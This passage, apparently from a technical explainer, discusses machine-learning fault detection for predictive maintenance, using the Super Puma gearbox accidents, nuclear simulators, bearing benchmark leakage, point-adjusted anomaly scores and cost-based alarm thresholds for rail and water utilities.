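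The crack had mostly grown beneath the surface. Three patches of the outer race, totalling 28 square millimetres, shed flakes before the accident. The maintenance rules called for removing the gearbox after 50 square millimetres of particles had accumulated, or after a single sufficiently large particle, such as one 2 millimetres long. A test programme the manufacturer started after the G-REDL accident showed that the chip detection system caught only 12% of the debris. If that rate applied evenly, the detectors would have caught about 3 of the 28 square millimetres, and the gear would have had to shed more than 400 for them to collect 50. AIBN notes that nobody fully examined the chip detectors' performance until after the second accident.

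This is why it helps to ask whether a signal was lost or absent. A lost signal is in the data or someone already has it, and better software, clearer procedures or a second reader can recover it. If the signal is absent, there is nothing to recover, so the operator has to add a sensor, redesign the part or replace it on a fixed schedule.

After the LN-OJF accident, the manufacturer combined these approaches. A new magnetic plug raised the share of debris caught from 12% to 50%, inspections became more frequent, and the permitted life of the gears was cut in steps to 1,100 flying hours. LN-OJF's gearbox had flown 1,340 hours, so that limit would have retired its gears before they broke. However, the limit would not protect against a crack that formed sooner, and AIBN estimated only that the crack in LN-OJF's gearbox grew within the last 260 hours. Because it might be impossible to build a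 warning system that is efficient enough and gives enough warning, AIBN recommended a design requirement that no failure of an internal gearbox part should be catastrophic.

### What machine learning could have changed

Investigators partly tested this on G-REDL. Between 2004 and 2009, GE Aviation developed Advanced Anomaly Detection for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The method uses fleet data to model each gearbox component's normal vibration, then compares every new flight with that model. It works on the same principle as the anomaly detectors described earlier, though Jarvis and Sleight do not call it machine learning. In GE Aviation's trials, it outperformed fixed limits at finding both helicopter problems and instrument faults. When investigators had GE Aviation run it on G-REDL's data, it found no anomaly related to the planet gear, whose readings were well within the fleet's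 normal range.

The sensors explain much of this result. Bearing vibration is weak and fades with distance. According to the training notes for the monitoring system, a sensor more than one bearing diameter away is less likely to pick up a useful signal. A planet gear also moves around the gearbox as it turns, so the path from the bearing to the accelerometer keeps changing. The system took readings from the second-stage planet bearings only every 45 minutes, in steady flight, and took the last one nearly 40 minutes before the gearbox failed. In every case of outer-race spalling on this helicopter type between the accident and August 2010, metal debris revealed the damage, while the vibration had not changed.

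The test was not perfectly fair, because a software error had made some of the bearing indicators given to the method invalid. The manufacturer's designers also calculated new indicators from the raw vibration data and found that two had risen during G-REDL's final weeks. They took the rise as a sign of general wear in the ring gears and said that it would not have led them to propose any maintenance. A model trained on raw vibration might therefore have had slightly more useful information than one trained on the standard indicators. But to distinguish this rise from ordinary wear, it would have needed recordings from other gearboxes with cracked planet gears, and nobody had a collection of those.

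The most useful software on G-REDL would have been a simple rule that read the raw chip count and ignored the state of the card. It would have raised the alarm on 24 March. An image classifier might have identified the particles differently from the engineers the next day, if someone had collected photographs of gearbox particles to train it. On LN-OJF, there would have been no data for either to use.

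Later research has tried to improve sensors as well as models. AIBN reports that sensors Cranfield University placed inside a helicopter gearbox detected faults better than external sensors, but the data were limited and the equipment was unsuitable for service. *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) proposes a physics-based method for finding gear faults early in aircraft drivetrains, but still describes early fault detection in rotating machinery as "fundamentally unresolved".

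### Examples that operators throw away

Even with better sensors, examples would have been scarce. From 2001 to 2016, the two helicopter types had 8 recorded cases of outer-race spalling on second-stage planet gears and 21 of inner-race spalling. At that rate, collecting 100 outer-race cases would take 200 years.

More examples probably existed. Fewer than 10% of the gears reached their intended operating time, and workshops rejected most gears for indentations, corrosion or pitting. As far as AIBN could establish, between the two accidents the manufacturer did not cut open any second-stage planet gears scrapped during overhaul. Nobody knows how many contained cracks like the one on LN-OJF. After the 2016 accident, the manufacturer examined nearly 500 used planet gears and found indentations or tiny pits on almost all of them.

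The earlier anomaly-detection trials had the same problem. During two trial periods, GE Aviation could not obtain any workshop reports on the gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal debris, so it could not learn which of its alarms were right. Jarvis and Sleight recommended a process for sending these reports to operators.

Inspecting the inside of parts removed from service is often the cheapest way to get labelled examples of faults. Suppose a railway scraps 200 axle bearings a year, and a technician needs an hour to cut open and photograph each one. If 3% have hidden cracks, the railway gains six confirmed examples a year for 200 hours of work, when it might otherwise wait years for one bearing to fail in service. Nobody can match a crack to the vibration data unless the technician records the bearing's serial number and removal date. These inspections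 become more valuable once a model is in use, because the repairs it prompts prevent failures that would have provided examples.

Researchers can collect more examples of faults when many machines share a design. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a research review, describes work by Wade and colleagues using vibration data from 600 aircraft nose gearboxes, 40 of which had confirmed faults. Even 40 can be too few. If those faults were split evenly among four types and the researchers kept a quarter of the cases for testing, they would have seven or eight examples of each type for training and two or three for testing.

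The number of examples also doesn't show how much they differ. A Puma helicopter crashed in Brunei in 1980 after a very similar gearbox failure, and its gearbox had been shedding large amounts of metal for weeks. G-REDL's detectors collected one particle before the day of the accident, and LN-OJF's collected none. A model trained on the Brunei case would have learned to associate this kind of failure with plenty of debris, and would probably have rated both later helicopters as healthy.

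### Nuclear plants and their simulators

Most nuclear plants have thousands of sensors but no recording of a serious accident. Developers therefore train most fault-diagnosis models for reactors on data from simulators, programs that calculate how pressures, temperatures and flows change when something breaks. They can simulate a burst steam-generator tube several hundred times, varying the leak size and power level, and label every run correctly because they chose the fault.

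Simulating faults solves the shortage of examples but does not show that the plant's own sensors could register them. A simulated sensor responds as its programmers specified, so it may lack the noise, delay and gradual loss of accuracy found in real sensors.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, gives two reasons why models trained in simulation do worse on real equipment. The simulator reproduces the physics imperfectly, and the real machine drifts with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while the simulator stays the same. Both problems also apply to reactors. Suppose a simulator treats a coolant pump as new, but the real pump has lost 2% of its flow over ten years. A model that learned from that simulator to associate a 2% loss of flow with a small leak could report a leak on a healthy plant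 every day.

Developers can check for this in stages. They can first test the model on a second simulator that uses different equations, to see whether it has learned the quirks of the first. They can then use a test loop, a scaled-down coolant circuit that usually has electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A test loop has real pumps, sensors and noise, and engineers can open a valve to imitate a leak, but its size and layout differ from the plant's. Finally, they can test the model on recordings from the plant itself. These include healthy operation and minor events such as a pump trip, so they can reveal false alarms and errors on common faults, but they give little evidence of how the model would handle a major pipe break. A developer who reports accuracy only on the simulator used for training has done none of these checks, and the score may be misleading.

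Studies from other industries show how much performance can fall between a simulator and a real plant, although their figures can't be applied directly to reactors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared fault detectors on a simulated industrial process and on data from a real plant, using disturbances created in the same way for both and a stated limit on false alarms. Performance on the simulator did not carry over to the plant. The disturbances imitated deliberate interference, but earlier work cited in the study had reached the same conclusion for ordinary process faults. The study also notes that the benefits of a larger model are easier to demonstrate on a simulator, while the drawbacks, including having to get approval and collect labelled data, arise at the plant.

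Even the real data in that study covered a narrow range of conditions. Steady running made up 96.4% of the labelled segments, and none came from startup, shutdown or periods of trouble. A reactor that runs at constant power for months would produce similarly unbalanced records. A detector could perform well on those records and then raise false alarms throughout the next restart.

*FactoryNet* (2026) reports how well fault detectors trained on simulated industrial robots work on real data. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on an unadjusted simulator scored 0.61 on real motor-current data. After the researchers adjusted the simulator to match one fault, a changed load on one robot, the score rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. When the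 detector used the error in joint position instead, the adjusted simulator helped only after they had also reproduced the timing of the real data recorder. The score was then 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 without the timing.

The improvement is large, but the researchers needed real recordings of the fault to make the adjustment, and the improvement did not carry over to a second robot. Nuclear operators have no recordings of a major pipe break to adjust a simulator with, but they can use data from pump trips, valve tests and planned shutdowns to check many of the same equations. The simulator's predictions about the break itself still depend on theory and on experiments in test loops.

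When developers don't know the exact pump wear, valve speed or sensor error, they can also run the simulator with many combinations of these values, so that the model does not come to depend on a single set. This is called domain randomisation. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes accelerator studies in which controllers trained this way worked on real machines with little or no further training. The technique covers only the quantities that the simulator contains, so the model will not learn about a partly blocked sensor line if the simulator has no setting for one.

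### Synthetic faults, borrowed data and physics

#### Synthetic faults

Engineers make synthetic faults by simulation, by altering recordings from healthy machines, or by deliberately damaging a part and running it on a test rig. Each method can supply many labelled examples of a known fault, including at fault sizes and machine speeds that service data may not cover.

Deliberate damage tends to be easier to detect than natural damage. The Case Western Reserve University bearing data, a common benchmark, come from a two-horsepower electric motor. *From Noise to Prognosis* describes how the experimenters fitted bearings with artificial faults of three sizes and recorded vibration from accelerometers mounted close by. The motor's bearings also stay in one place, unlike those in a planet gear. Each fault was at full size when recording began, so the data don't show slow growth from a microscopic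 pit, and a model trained on them cannot learn how long the warning period lasts.

Synthetic data also depends on its makers' assumptions and cannot include failures they have not imagined. Before 2016, the designers of the Super Puma gearbox expected a damaged planet gear to shed a lot of metal before it broke. Anyone simulating failures for training data would probably have included that debris in every run. A model trained on those runs would have learned to treat a gear without debris as healthy, and it would have scored well on simulated tests. AIBN concluded that LN-OJF failed in a way that nobody had anticipated or assessed.

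#### Transfer between machines

An operator with few failures to learn from can use data from someone who has more. In transfer learning, developers train a model on one group of machines and adapt it to another, often with little or no labelled data from the second.

Faults inside a power transformer break down the insulating oil and produce gases that a laboratory can measure. The same gas levels can mean different things in transformers of different age, size and design. *Feature-Weighted MMD-CORAL for Domain Adaptation in Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes these differences as a fundamental challenge in diagnosing transformer faults. Its method adjusts the data from two fleets so that their measurements have similar overall distributions and correlations, and gives some measurements more weight.

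Matching the fleets can go wrong when one has a much higher fault rate. Suppose 20% of the transformers in the training data are faulty, because the laboratory mostly received samples from suspect units, but a utility has only 20 faulty transformers out of 1,000, or 2%. If the adjustment makes the two groups look fully alike, the model will label about 200 of the utility's transformers as faulty, and at least 180 of those will be false alarms. A developer can correct for this with a good estimate of the utility's fault rate, but making that estimate requires some confirmed faults.

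*Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) points out that current transfer methods assume the two groups are similar enough and every part of the data is equally easy to transfer. An operator can't be sure that either is true. In the *FactoryNet* experiments, a model that recognised which step of a task one robot was performing worked only weakly on another robot. Detectors trained on real faults worked within a session on fault types they had seen, but performed close to chance on new types.

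#### Physics-based constraints

Physical laws can reveal some faults without examples of past failures. In steady operation, the mass of water entering a steam generator must equal the mass of steam and water leaving it. If the meters show 500 kilograms a second entering and only 480 leaving, something is leaking or a meter is wrong. Developers can train a model with a penalty for predictions that violate this balance, or they can check the balance separately.

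Sensor accuracy limits how small a leak the balance can detect. If each of two flow meters has a typical error of 1%, or 5 kilograms a second, and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a typical error of about 7 kilograms a second. A leak of 3 kilograms a second would be too small to distinguish from that error. Averaging over several hours reduces random error, but it does not correct a meter that always reads 1% high. The balance also cannot detect a crack that has not yet begun to leak.

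A physical rule also gives wrong results if engineers put the wrong numbers into it. G-REDL's monitoring system used the speed of an engine drive shaft and the gear ratios to calculate how fast each part of the gearbox was turning, and from that the vibration pattern that a damaged bearing should produce. The ratios for the module that held the planet gears were wrong, so every indicator based on these patterns was invalid for that module. The system still produced values for those indicators, and investigators found the error only when they reviewed the data after the crash.

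## Testing a fault detector before it is used

Before using a fault detector, an operator needs to know how many faults it will miss and how many false alarms it will raise on the operator's own equipment. Published scores are often much too high to be a guide, because some researchers test a detector on data that closely resemble its training data and some count successes too generously.

### Precision, recall and the F1 score

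Suppose a waterworks tests a detector on 1,000 daily pump readings. Technicians confirm that the pump was faulty in 20 of them and healthy in the other 980.

| | Pump was faulty | Pump was healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raised an alarm | 16 | 24 |
| Detector raised no alarm | 4 | 956 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of faults that the detector finds, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.53. F1 is close to zero when either precision or recall is, so a detector can't get a high score by flagging every reading. On these readings, that would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 2% and an F1 score of 0.04. When there are several kinds of fault, researchers often calculate F1 for each kind and take the average, called macro-F1.

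Accuracy, the share of all readings that the detector classifies correctly, is 97.2% here, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 98%. F1, which is 0.53 here, avoids this problem because it leaves out the 956 healthy readings that caused no alarm. However, it gives missed faults and false alarms the same weight, although a missed fault can wreck a pump and a false alarm may take up an hour of a technician's time. F1 also falls if faults are rarer in service than in the test, because precision depends on the base rate.

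### Leakage between training and test data

Researchers split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to score it. Leakage occurs when the test set has something in common with the training set that data from new equipment would not. The model can then score well by memorizing the training data.

#### Pieces of the same recording

The Case Western Reserve University bearing data, the benchmark recordings of deliberately damaged motor bearings, are especially prone to leakage. Each recording lasts about 10 seconds, mostly at 12,000 samples a second. Researchers cut each recording into short windows to get more examples. With windows of 1,024 samples that overlap by half, one recording yields more than 230 windows. If the researchers then put a random 80% of the windows in the training set and test on the rest, about 96% of the test windows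 will overlap at least one training window.

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used this procedure until an audit of its own software revealed the overlap. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) measured the effect on another set of bearing recordings, NASA IMS. The same model scored 99.9% accuracy when overlapping windows were split at random, but averaged 13% when whole stretches of the recordings were held out for testing. Guessing among the four categories would give 25%. The 13% is not a reliable estimate of the model's ability, because there were only 16 stretches, some test sets lacked whole categories, and individual results ranged from 0% to 65%. But the experiment does show that the 99.9% was not evidence that the model could diagnose new recordings.

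#### Recordings of the same bearing

Holding out whole recordings is not always enough. In the Case Western data, each damaged bearing has a fault of one type and size, and the experimenters recorded it at four motor loads. Many researchers train on some loads and test on another, so the same bearings appear in both sets. A model can then identify a bearing from quirks in its vibration and output the label it learned for that bearing.

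Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained a neural network on three recordings, one each of a bearing with a damaged inner race, outer race or ball, and changed only the test data. Earlier comparisons had also changed the training data, so a lower score might have come from having fewer bearings to learn from. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, used larger training sets and several kinds of model. They kept each recording in a single set, so they did not measure how models score when pieces of the same recording are in both the training and test sets.

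| Test data from Case Western | Vieira and colleagues: AUROC | Knap and colleagues: best macro-F1, conventional model and neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the training recordings | 100% | Not tested |
| Same bearings at another load | 99.8–100% | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Different bearings | 63–64% | 0.40 and 0.51 |

An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier studies that shuffled windows at random and got perfect or near-perfect results, but they did not shuffle windows this way in this experiment. The macro-F1 scores for different bearings cover three fault types, so guessing would score about 0.33. The scores for another load also cover healthy bearings, so the two rows are not exactly comparable.

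Part of the drop may come from fault size. Knap and colleagues trained their models on the two smaller fault sizes and tested them on the largest, and no split of the Case Western data can fully separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new size. They also tested unseen bearings in data from Paderborn University, where the best scores were 0.33 and 0.36 across four categories. This is further evidence that models do worse on unseen bearings, but it is weak on its own because the test held out only one bearing per category.

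Training on more bearings improves the results, but they remain well below 100%. When Vieira and colleagues trained models on 12 damaged Case Western bearings and tested them on six others, the best model had an AUROC of 85%. To find 90% of the faults of each type, it would have raised false alarms on 27% to 42% of the cases without that type of fault. The data contain only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor, so the researchers had to train on one and test on the other. Tests on these data therefore can't show how false alarms vary across many healthy bearings.

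#### Choosing the wrong model

Leakage can also make the worse of two models score higher. Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings with some measurements that partly indicated a fault and others that only identified the bearing. The best possible accuracy from the fault measurements was 90.3%. When the test used bearings from the training set, a logistic regression model exceeded that limit and beat a small decision tree, because it could memorise more bearings. On new bearings, the tree was more accurate when at least four bearings were used for training.

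The results on the real data were similar. The 85% came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees and here used vibration measures chosen by engineers. The best version of the neural network scored 75%. The neural network did better on data from the University of Ottawa, at 93% against 86%, so an operator needs to compare both kinds of model on its own equipment. Across the data sets, training on more bearings raised scores even when the amount of training stayed the same. An hour of recordings from each of ten bearings is therefore likely to be more useful than ten hours from one.

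Leakage between training and test data remains common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%. The corrected procedure in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* holds out a load, which removes the overlapping windows but leaves the same bearings in both the training and test data. *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) does the same because bearing identities "are not consistently available". Researchers can work out a damaged bearing's identity from the fault's type, size and position, as Vieira and colleagues did. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) also holds out operating conditions, but states that this does not test independent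 bearings.

### Point adjustment

Test results can overstate a detector's performance even when the training and test data are properly separate. Many anomaly detectors score every second or minute of data, and researchers compare the moments a detector flags with the moments when something was wrong. Point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, credits the detector with catching an entire fault period if it flags any moment in that period. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an operator investigate.

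A hypothetical test lasts 1,000 minutes and includes one fault that lasts 100 minutes. The detector flags one minute of the fault and five minutes of normal operation.

| Method of counting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the minutes it flagged | 17% | 1% | 0.02 |
| After point adjustment | 95% | 100% | 0.98 |

Point adjustment counts all 100 minutes of the fault as detected because the detector flagged one of them, but it still counts the false alarms as five minutes. An operator would have received six alerts, five of them false. The score would be the same if the correct alert came in the hundredth minute, when it might be too late to help.

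A random detector can do well by this method too. If it flags each minute with a 3% chance, it has about a 95% chance of hitting the 100-minute fault at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). It would also flag about 27 of the 900 healthy minutes. When it hits the fault, its F1 is about 0.88 with the adjustment and about 0.05 without it. Longer faults make this easier. For a fault of 1,000 minutes in a 10,000-minute test, flagging 0.3% of minutes gives the same chance of a hit and an adjusted F1 of about 0.99.

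Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, proved this mathematically and tested it on five common data sets. With point adjustment, random scores could beat most of the leading methods of the time. Without it, those methods were little or no better than an untrained neural network. An untrained network's output is close to zero, so its anomaly score, the difference between input and output, is roughly the size of the input. It therefore gives high scores to unusually large sensor readings, which was enough to find many of the anomalies.

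This finding led researchers to adopt other measures. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for the whole fault only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacements on 250 recordings with one anomaly each. With every replacement, a single run of random alerts came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the recordings. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, that share rose to 98% for affiliation F1, which rewards alerts for being close in time to the fault. It reached only 8% for VUS-PR, which is based on precision and recall at many thresholds. Repeating random alerts gains little on VUS-PR because their precision can't be much higher than the base rate.

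Lyu's paper is a single-author preprint that compared the random runs with only six established detectors. Still, a buyer should ask a supplier how many times it trained a model before choosing which result to advertise. Knap and colleagues found that a neural network's average score over three runs was never higher than the single result they had first recorded.

### Detectors on the SWaT water testbed

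The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a scaled-down water treatment plant with six stages, including chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. Its best-known data set covers 11 days of readings from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). The plant ran normally for the first seven days. Researchers carried out 41 attacks during the last four, according to Kim and colleagues. About 12% of the test readings were taken during attacks.

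Published F1 scores on the same data set vary widely. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.98 and gives 0.88 and 0.94 for two earlier detectors. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), two neural networks scored 0.42. That study compared them with random scores and with principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method that learns which measurements normally change together.

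| Detector on SWaT | F1 | Affiliation F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| PCA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Random scores beat all three real detectors on affiliation F1. *RoCA* (2025) found that affiliation F1 on SWaT was so high for almost every method that it could hardly distinguish them, and that a simple baseline beat many neural networks. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes such results easier to recognise with a correction. It subtracts the score expected from a random detector, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the random one, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neural networks' F1 of 0.42 becomes 0.37, and PCA's affiliation F1 of 0.62 becomes −0.26.

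An AUROC of around 0.9 means that the detectors usually gave attacked moments higher scores than normal ones, so the low F1 may be partly due to where the researchers set the alarm threshold. But the neural networks' advantage over PCA was small. On WADI, a scaled-down water distribution network with 123 sensors and actuators, PCA did slightly better than both networks, with an F1 of 0.33 against 0.29.

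Many SWaT scores cannot be compared because the methods behind them differ. *DARTs* (2025) reports all its results with point adjustment, while *PhaseNet++* (2026) deliberately leaves it out. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1. Finding that threshold requires labelled attacks, which SWaT has only in its last four days. Unless researchers set some of those attacks aside for choosing the threshold, they tune the detector on the same data they test it on.

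The order of the readings also matters. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) pooled the normal and attack readings for most of its detectors and split them without regard to time, so readings from the same attack could be used both to set the threshold and to test the detector. The paper kept another detector's data in time order, which it describes as stricter, and warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

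Even a fair score on SWaT would be weak evidence that a detector is useful for predictive maintenance. SWaT's anomalies are deliberate attacks, which can change a valve or a reading suddenly, whereas a bearing may wear out over months. Its eleven days of data are also too short to include a change of season or a pump overhaul. WADI's test data contain only 15 anomalous periods. A detector that found 12 of them would have a recall of 80%, but its true recall on similar attacks could plausibly be from 52% to 96%.

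### Testing on the operator's own equipment

An operator can avoid most of these problems by designing its own test or by writing the test design into its contract with the supplier. Published rankings are not enough to choose a detector. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports that it remains unclear which detectors perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

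#### Splitting by machine, site and time

The test data should differ from the training data in the same ways that data from the equipment in service will. If crews will replace bearings, the test should use bearings that were not in the training data. Maintenance records often identify the sensor but not the bearing, so Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping all data from some sensors out of training and using it for the test. Because a sensor can also pick up vibration from the bearing next to it, they prefer to hold out groups of neighbouring sensors or entire machines. A utility that buys a model trained elsewhere should test it on a whole site whose data the supplier has not used.

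The test data should also come from a later period than the training data. Otherwise the model can learn from readings taken after the ones it is tested on, which cannot happen in service.

Testing a detector on later years and on stations left out of training leaves little data for the test. Suppose a utility has 40 pumps, split evenly among five stations, and four years of records. If it trains a model on the first three years at four stations and tests it on the fourth year at the fifth station, it uses 60% of the data for training and 5% for testing. Repeating this with each station in turn gives 40 pump-years of test data. If one pump in ten develops a bearing fault each year, the test data will contain about four faults, so the utility may need to pool its records with other utilities.

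Developers also need a third set of data, called a validation set, for choosing the alarm threshold and other settings, as in *From Patterns to Threats* (2026). The validation set needs the same separation as the test set. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) holds out whole bearings for its final test of remaining-life estimates, but reports that its validation results are optimistic because they come from randomly chosen windows.

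#### Counting faults and warning time

A maintenance planner deals with faults and work orders, so the test should count those instead of minutes. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a way to count each fault once, however long it lasts. If the five healthy minutes flagged in the 100-minute example were separate, this method gives one fault found and five false alarms, which is a precision of 17%.

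A test should also limit when an alarm counts as a detection. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a measure that credits a detector only if it raises an alarm within a set time after the anomaly begins. For predictive maintenance, counting back from the failure is more useful. Suppose a new bearing and a crew take 20 days to arrive. A detector that raised an alarm before 10 of 12 failures would seem to have a recall of 83%, but if only seven of those alarms came at least 20 days ahead, its recall counting only useful alarms would be 58%.

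The utility should also set an earliest date for an alarm to count as correct. A detector that flags every pump once a month will have raised an alarm before every failure, but only by coincidence. The utility could accept alarms between 90 and 20 days before a failure and count all earlier ones as false, unless an inspection finds damage. It should then report false alarms per pump per year, which planners can convert into hours of work.

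#### Comparing with a simple threshold

The test should include the fixed vibration limit that the utility already uses, and perhaps a simple statistical model. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) found that linear regression, which predicts each reading from a weighted sum of earlier ones, consistently outperformed recent neural networks on many anomaly benchmarks and needed far less computing. The paper promotes its own method, but the result agrees with PCA's performance on the water data.

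For a fair comparison, the utility should adjust each detector's threshold on the validation data until they all raise the same number of false alarms. It can then compare how many faults each detector finds and how early. If the new model finds 9 of 12 faults and the fixed limit finds 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. The fixed limit is also easier to explain and maintain.

### Running the model beside existing practice

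Even a careful test on stored data leaves out some of what happens in service. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026), a case study on real industrial data, describes its results as best-case performance under controlled evaluation. The next step is a trial in which the model raises alarms from live data, but nobody changes the maintenance schedule because of them.

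Before the trial, the utility should freeze the model and its threshold and set the rules for judging success. The software should store every score with the time it became available, since data that arrive six hours late in service may appear on time in the historian. Scheduled inspections and existing alarms should continue unchanged. Planners should not see the model's output. If they repaired a pump early because of it, nobody would learn whether the pump would have failed. One engineer outside the planning team can review the most serious alarms and order an inspection if there is a danger to people or the water supply. The trial record should mark those cases separately.

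Technicians should inspect a random sample of the pumps that the model rates as healthy, as well as those it flags, using a method that could reveal hidden damage. If they inspect only the pumps it flags, they will find its false alarms but not the faults it misses. They can also run planned tests with failing sensors, because sensors rarely fail often enough by chance to test the model.

A trial provides much better evidence about false alarms than about missed faults. Suppose a utility runs a model on 200 pumps for a year. If the model raises 40 false alarms, the utility has a fairly good estimate of the rate, one per pump every five years. But if 3% of the pumps develop a serious fault, the model has only about six to find. Even if it finds all six, its true recall could be as low as 61%, because a model with that recall has about a 5% chance of finding them all. If the trial ran for two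 years and the model found all 12 faults, that lower limit would rise to 78%.

### Faults that no test includes

A test measures performance only on the kinds of fault it contains, so a model that finds every worn bearing in a trial may still miss a cracked shaft. Vieira and colleagues note that when a classifier trained on known faults raises no alarm, this means only that it has found no known fault. An operator's screen should therefore not describe the machine as healthy on that basis.

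Developers can partly check how a model handles unfamiliar faults by removing one type of fault from the training data and using it in the test. An anomaly detector trained without data from damaged cages, the parts that keep a bearing's balls apart, may still flag one as unusual. If it flags several types when each is left out in turn, there is some reason to expect it to flag others. But somebody has managed to record all of those types, and they may be easier to detect than the rest. The test also can't reveal a fault that the sensors don't register, like the crack in LN-OJF's gearbox.

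The acceptance report should list each type of fault in the test, with the number of cases, and each type in the failure analysis that was not tested. The operator has no measured recall for the untested types, so it needs to keep its inspections, independent protection or fixed replacement dates for them.

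## Setting alarm thresholds

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and on the consequences of each kind of error, and it only helps if somebody acts on the alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a railway takes 1,000,000 readings of its wheel bearings, and 100 of them come from faulty bearings. Its detectors flag 95% of the faulty readings and 0.1% of the others. That produces 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real, even though the detectors classify 99.9% of readings correctly.

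Because healthy readings outnumber faulty ones by almost 10,000 to one, even a very small error rate on healthy bearings produces more alarms than all the real faults do. For half of the alarms to be real, the detectors could wrongly flag only about one healthy reading in 10,500.

Before the reading, the odds that a bearing is faulty are 1 to 9,999. A faulty bearing is 950 times as likely as a healthy one to set off the alarm (95% ÷ 0.1%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 950 and raises the probability of a fault to 8.7%. A second alarm from an independent measurement would multiply the odds by 950 again, raising the probability to about 99%. But two readings of the same kind are rarely independent, because sunshine that warms a healthy bearing at one detector may also warm it at the next. Waiting for the second reading also uses up part of the warning period.

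### The cost rule

A 9% chance that a bearing is faulty can justify stopping a train. Let p be the probability that the bearing will fail before the railway has another chance to catch the fault, C the cost of stopping, and L the average cost of a missed failure. Stopping costs C whether or not the bearing is faulty, while carrying on costs p × L on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C/L.

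If a stop costs $10,000 and a missed failure costs $10 million, the threshold is a 0.1% probability of failure. If every faulty bearing in the example would fail without a stop, the probability after an alarm is 8.7%, which is 87 times the threshold. The crew should therefore stop for every alarm, even though more than nine in ten are false. For each fault it finds, the railway makes an average of 11 to 12 stops, which cost about $115,000 and avoid a $10 million loss.

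The rule assumes that stopping prevents the failure. If the crew's inspection would find only half of the faulty bearings, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. Crews could realistically miss faulty bearings. Wheel bearings are sealed and often show no visible sign of overheating, according to a notice from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, quoted in Trains' *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*.

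The next table compares three settings of the same detector on the same million readings. The figures in all three rows are invented, and the middle row is the example above.

| Alarm threshold | Faults found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost of stops | Cost of missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% | $2 million | $200 million | $202 million |
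| Middle | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | $11 million | $50 million | $61 million |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | $101 million | $10 million | $111 million |

The low setting costs more than the middle one, even though 1% of its alarms are real, which is ten times the 0.1% threshold. That 1% is an average over all its alarms. Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds about 9,000 alarms and finds only four more faults, so each extra alarm has about a 0.04% chance of being real. The railway should lower the setting only until the alarms it is adding have a 0.1% chance of being real.

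L also has to be an average. If the railway instead uses the cost of the worst derailment it can imagine, say $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.001%. That is below the base rate of 0.01%, so crews would have to stop for every bearing on every train. But the average can reasonably differ between trains. If a missed failure costs an average of $50 million on trains that carry hazardous materials, their threshold is 0.02%. This reasoning is consistent with FRA's notice, in which the agency called it "likely not appropriate" to let such a train continue without restrictions after a hot-bearing alert.

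### When crews stop believing alarms

The totals in the table apply only if crews act on every alarm. Crews who have found nothing wrong at nine stops out of ten have some reason to doubt the next alarm, and people often ignore some alarms after repeated false ones.

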